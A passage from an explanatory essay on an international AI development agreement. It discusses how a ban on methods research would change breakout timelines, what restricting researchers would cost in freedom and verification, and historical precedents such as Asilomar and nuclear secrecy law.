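In the worked example, suppose a ban kept anyone from doing the methods work in advance, which doubled that stage from 6 to 12 months. The whole breakout would then take 18 months with the original team, or between 14.2 and 15 with twice the researchers. The better-staffed state's advantage would grow from under two months to between three and four. But its rival would still have about four months more warning than without the ban, so the ban would be worthwhile for both.

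However, a government could lift the ban for its own researchers on the day it left the agreement. Scher points out that if AI systems become able to do the research themselves, a state would need only chips to continue in secret. Watching human researchers would then reveal much less.

### The cost to researchers

These measures would limit what thousands of people could study, publish and teach, where they could work and perhaps travel, although most had done nothing wrong. MIRI's draft would forbid anyone from funding, supervising, teaching or publishing prohibited research. A lecturer might not know whether a more efficient way to train a small model was still legal, and the definition of prohibited research could change during the course. Many people would presumably avoid the whole area, including some who could have made AI safer.

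Other fields have accepted limits on research. In 1975, biologists meeting at Asilomar in California voluntarily agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. American law treats information about nuclear weapons design as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. Courts have not settled whether this violates the right to free speech, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

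Scher warns that governments could use the verification measures for political repression and excessive surveillance, or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers could help authoritarian governments, but argue that a race to superintelligence threatens freedom more, since it might leave a handful of people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. This argument is much less persuasive to anyone who doubts that superintelligence is likely to arrive soon.

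Restricting researchers' movement could also make an agreement harder to verify. Researchers who can travel, change jobs and talk to foreign colleagues are more likely to hear about a secret project and be able to report it safely. A state could claim that a travel ban was meant to stop its researchers from helping violators abroad, while also using the ban to keep them available for its own breakout.

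An agreement could avoid some of these drawbacks by setting the chip cap low enough to give adequate warning even against a very good team, instead of trying to find out which side has the better researchers. In the worked example, the training stage would have to last 4.5 to 4.9 months instead of three to bring the better-staffed state's breakout time back to 12 months. This would mean cutting each side's chips by a third to two-fifths, or by less if the cut also slowed experiments. Both sides would then have less computing power for ordinary AI services, even if their researchers were equally good.
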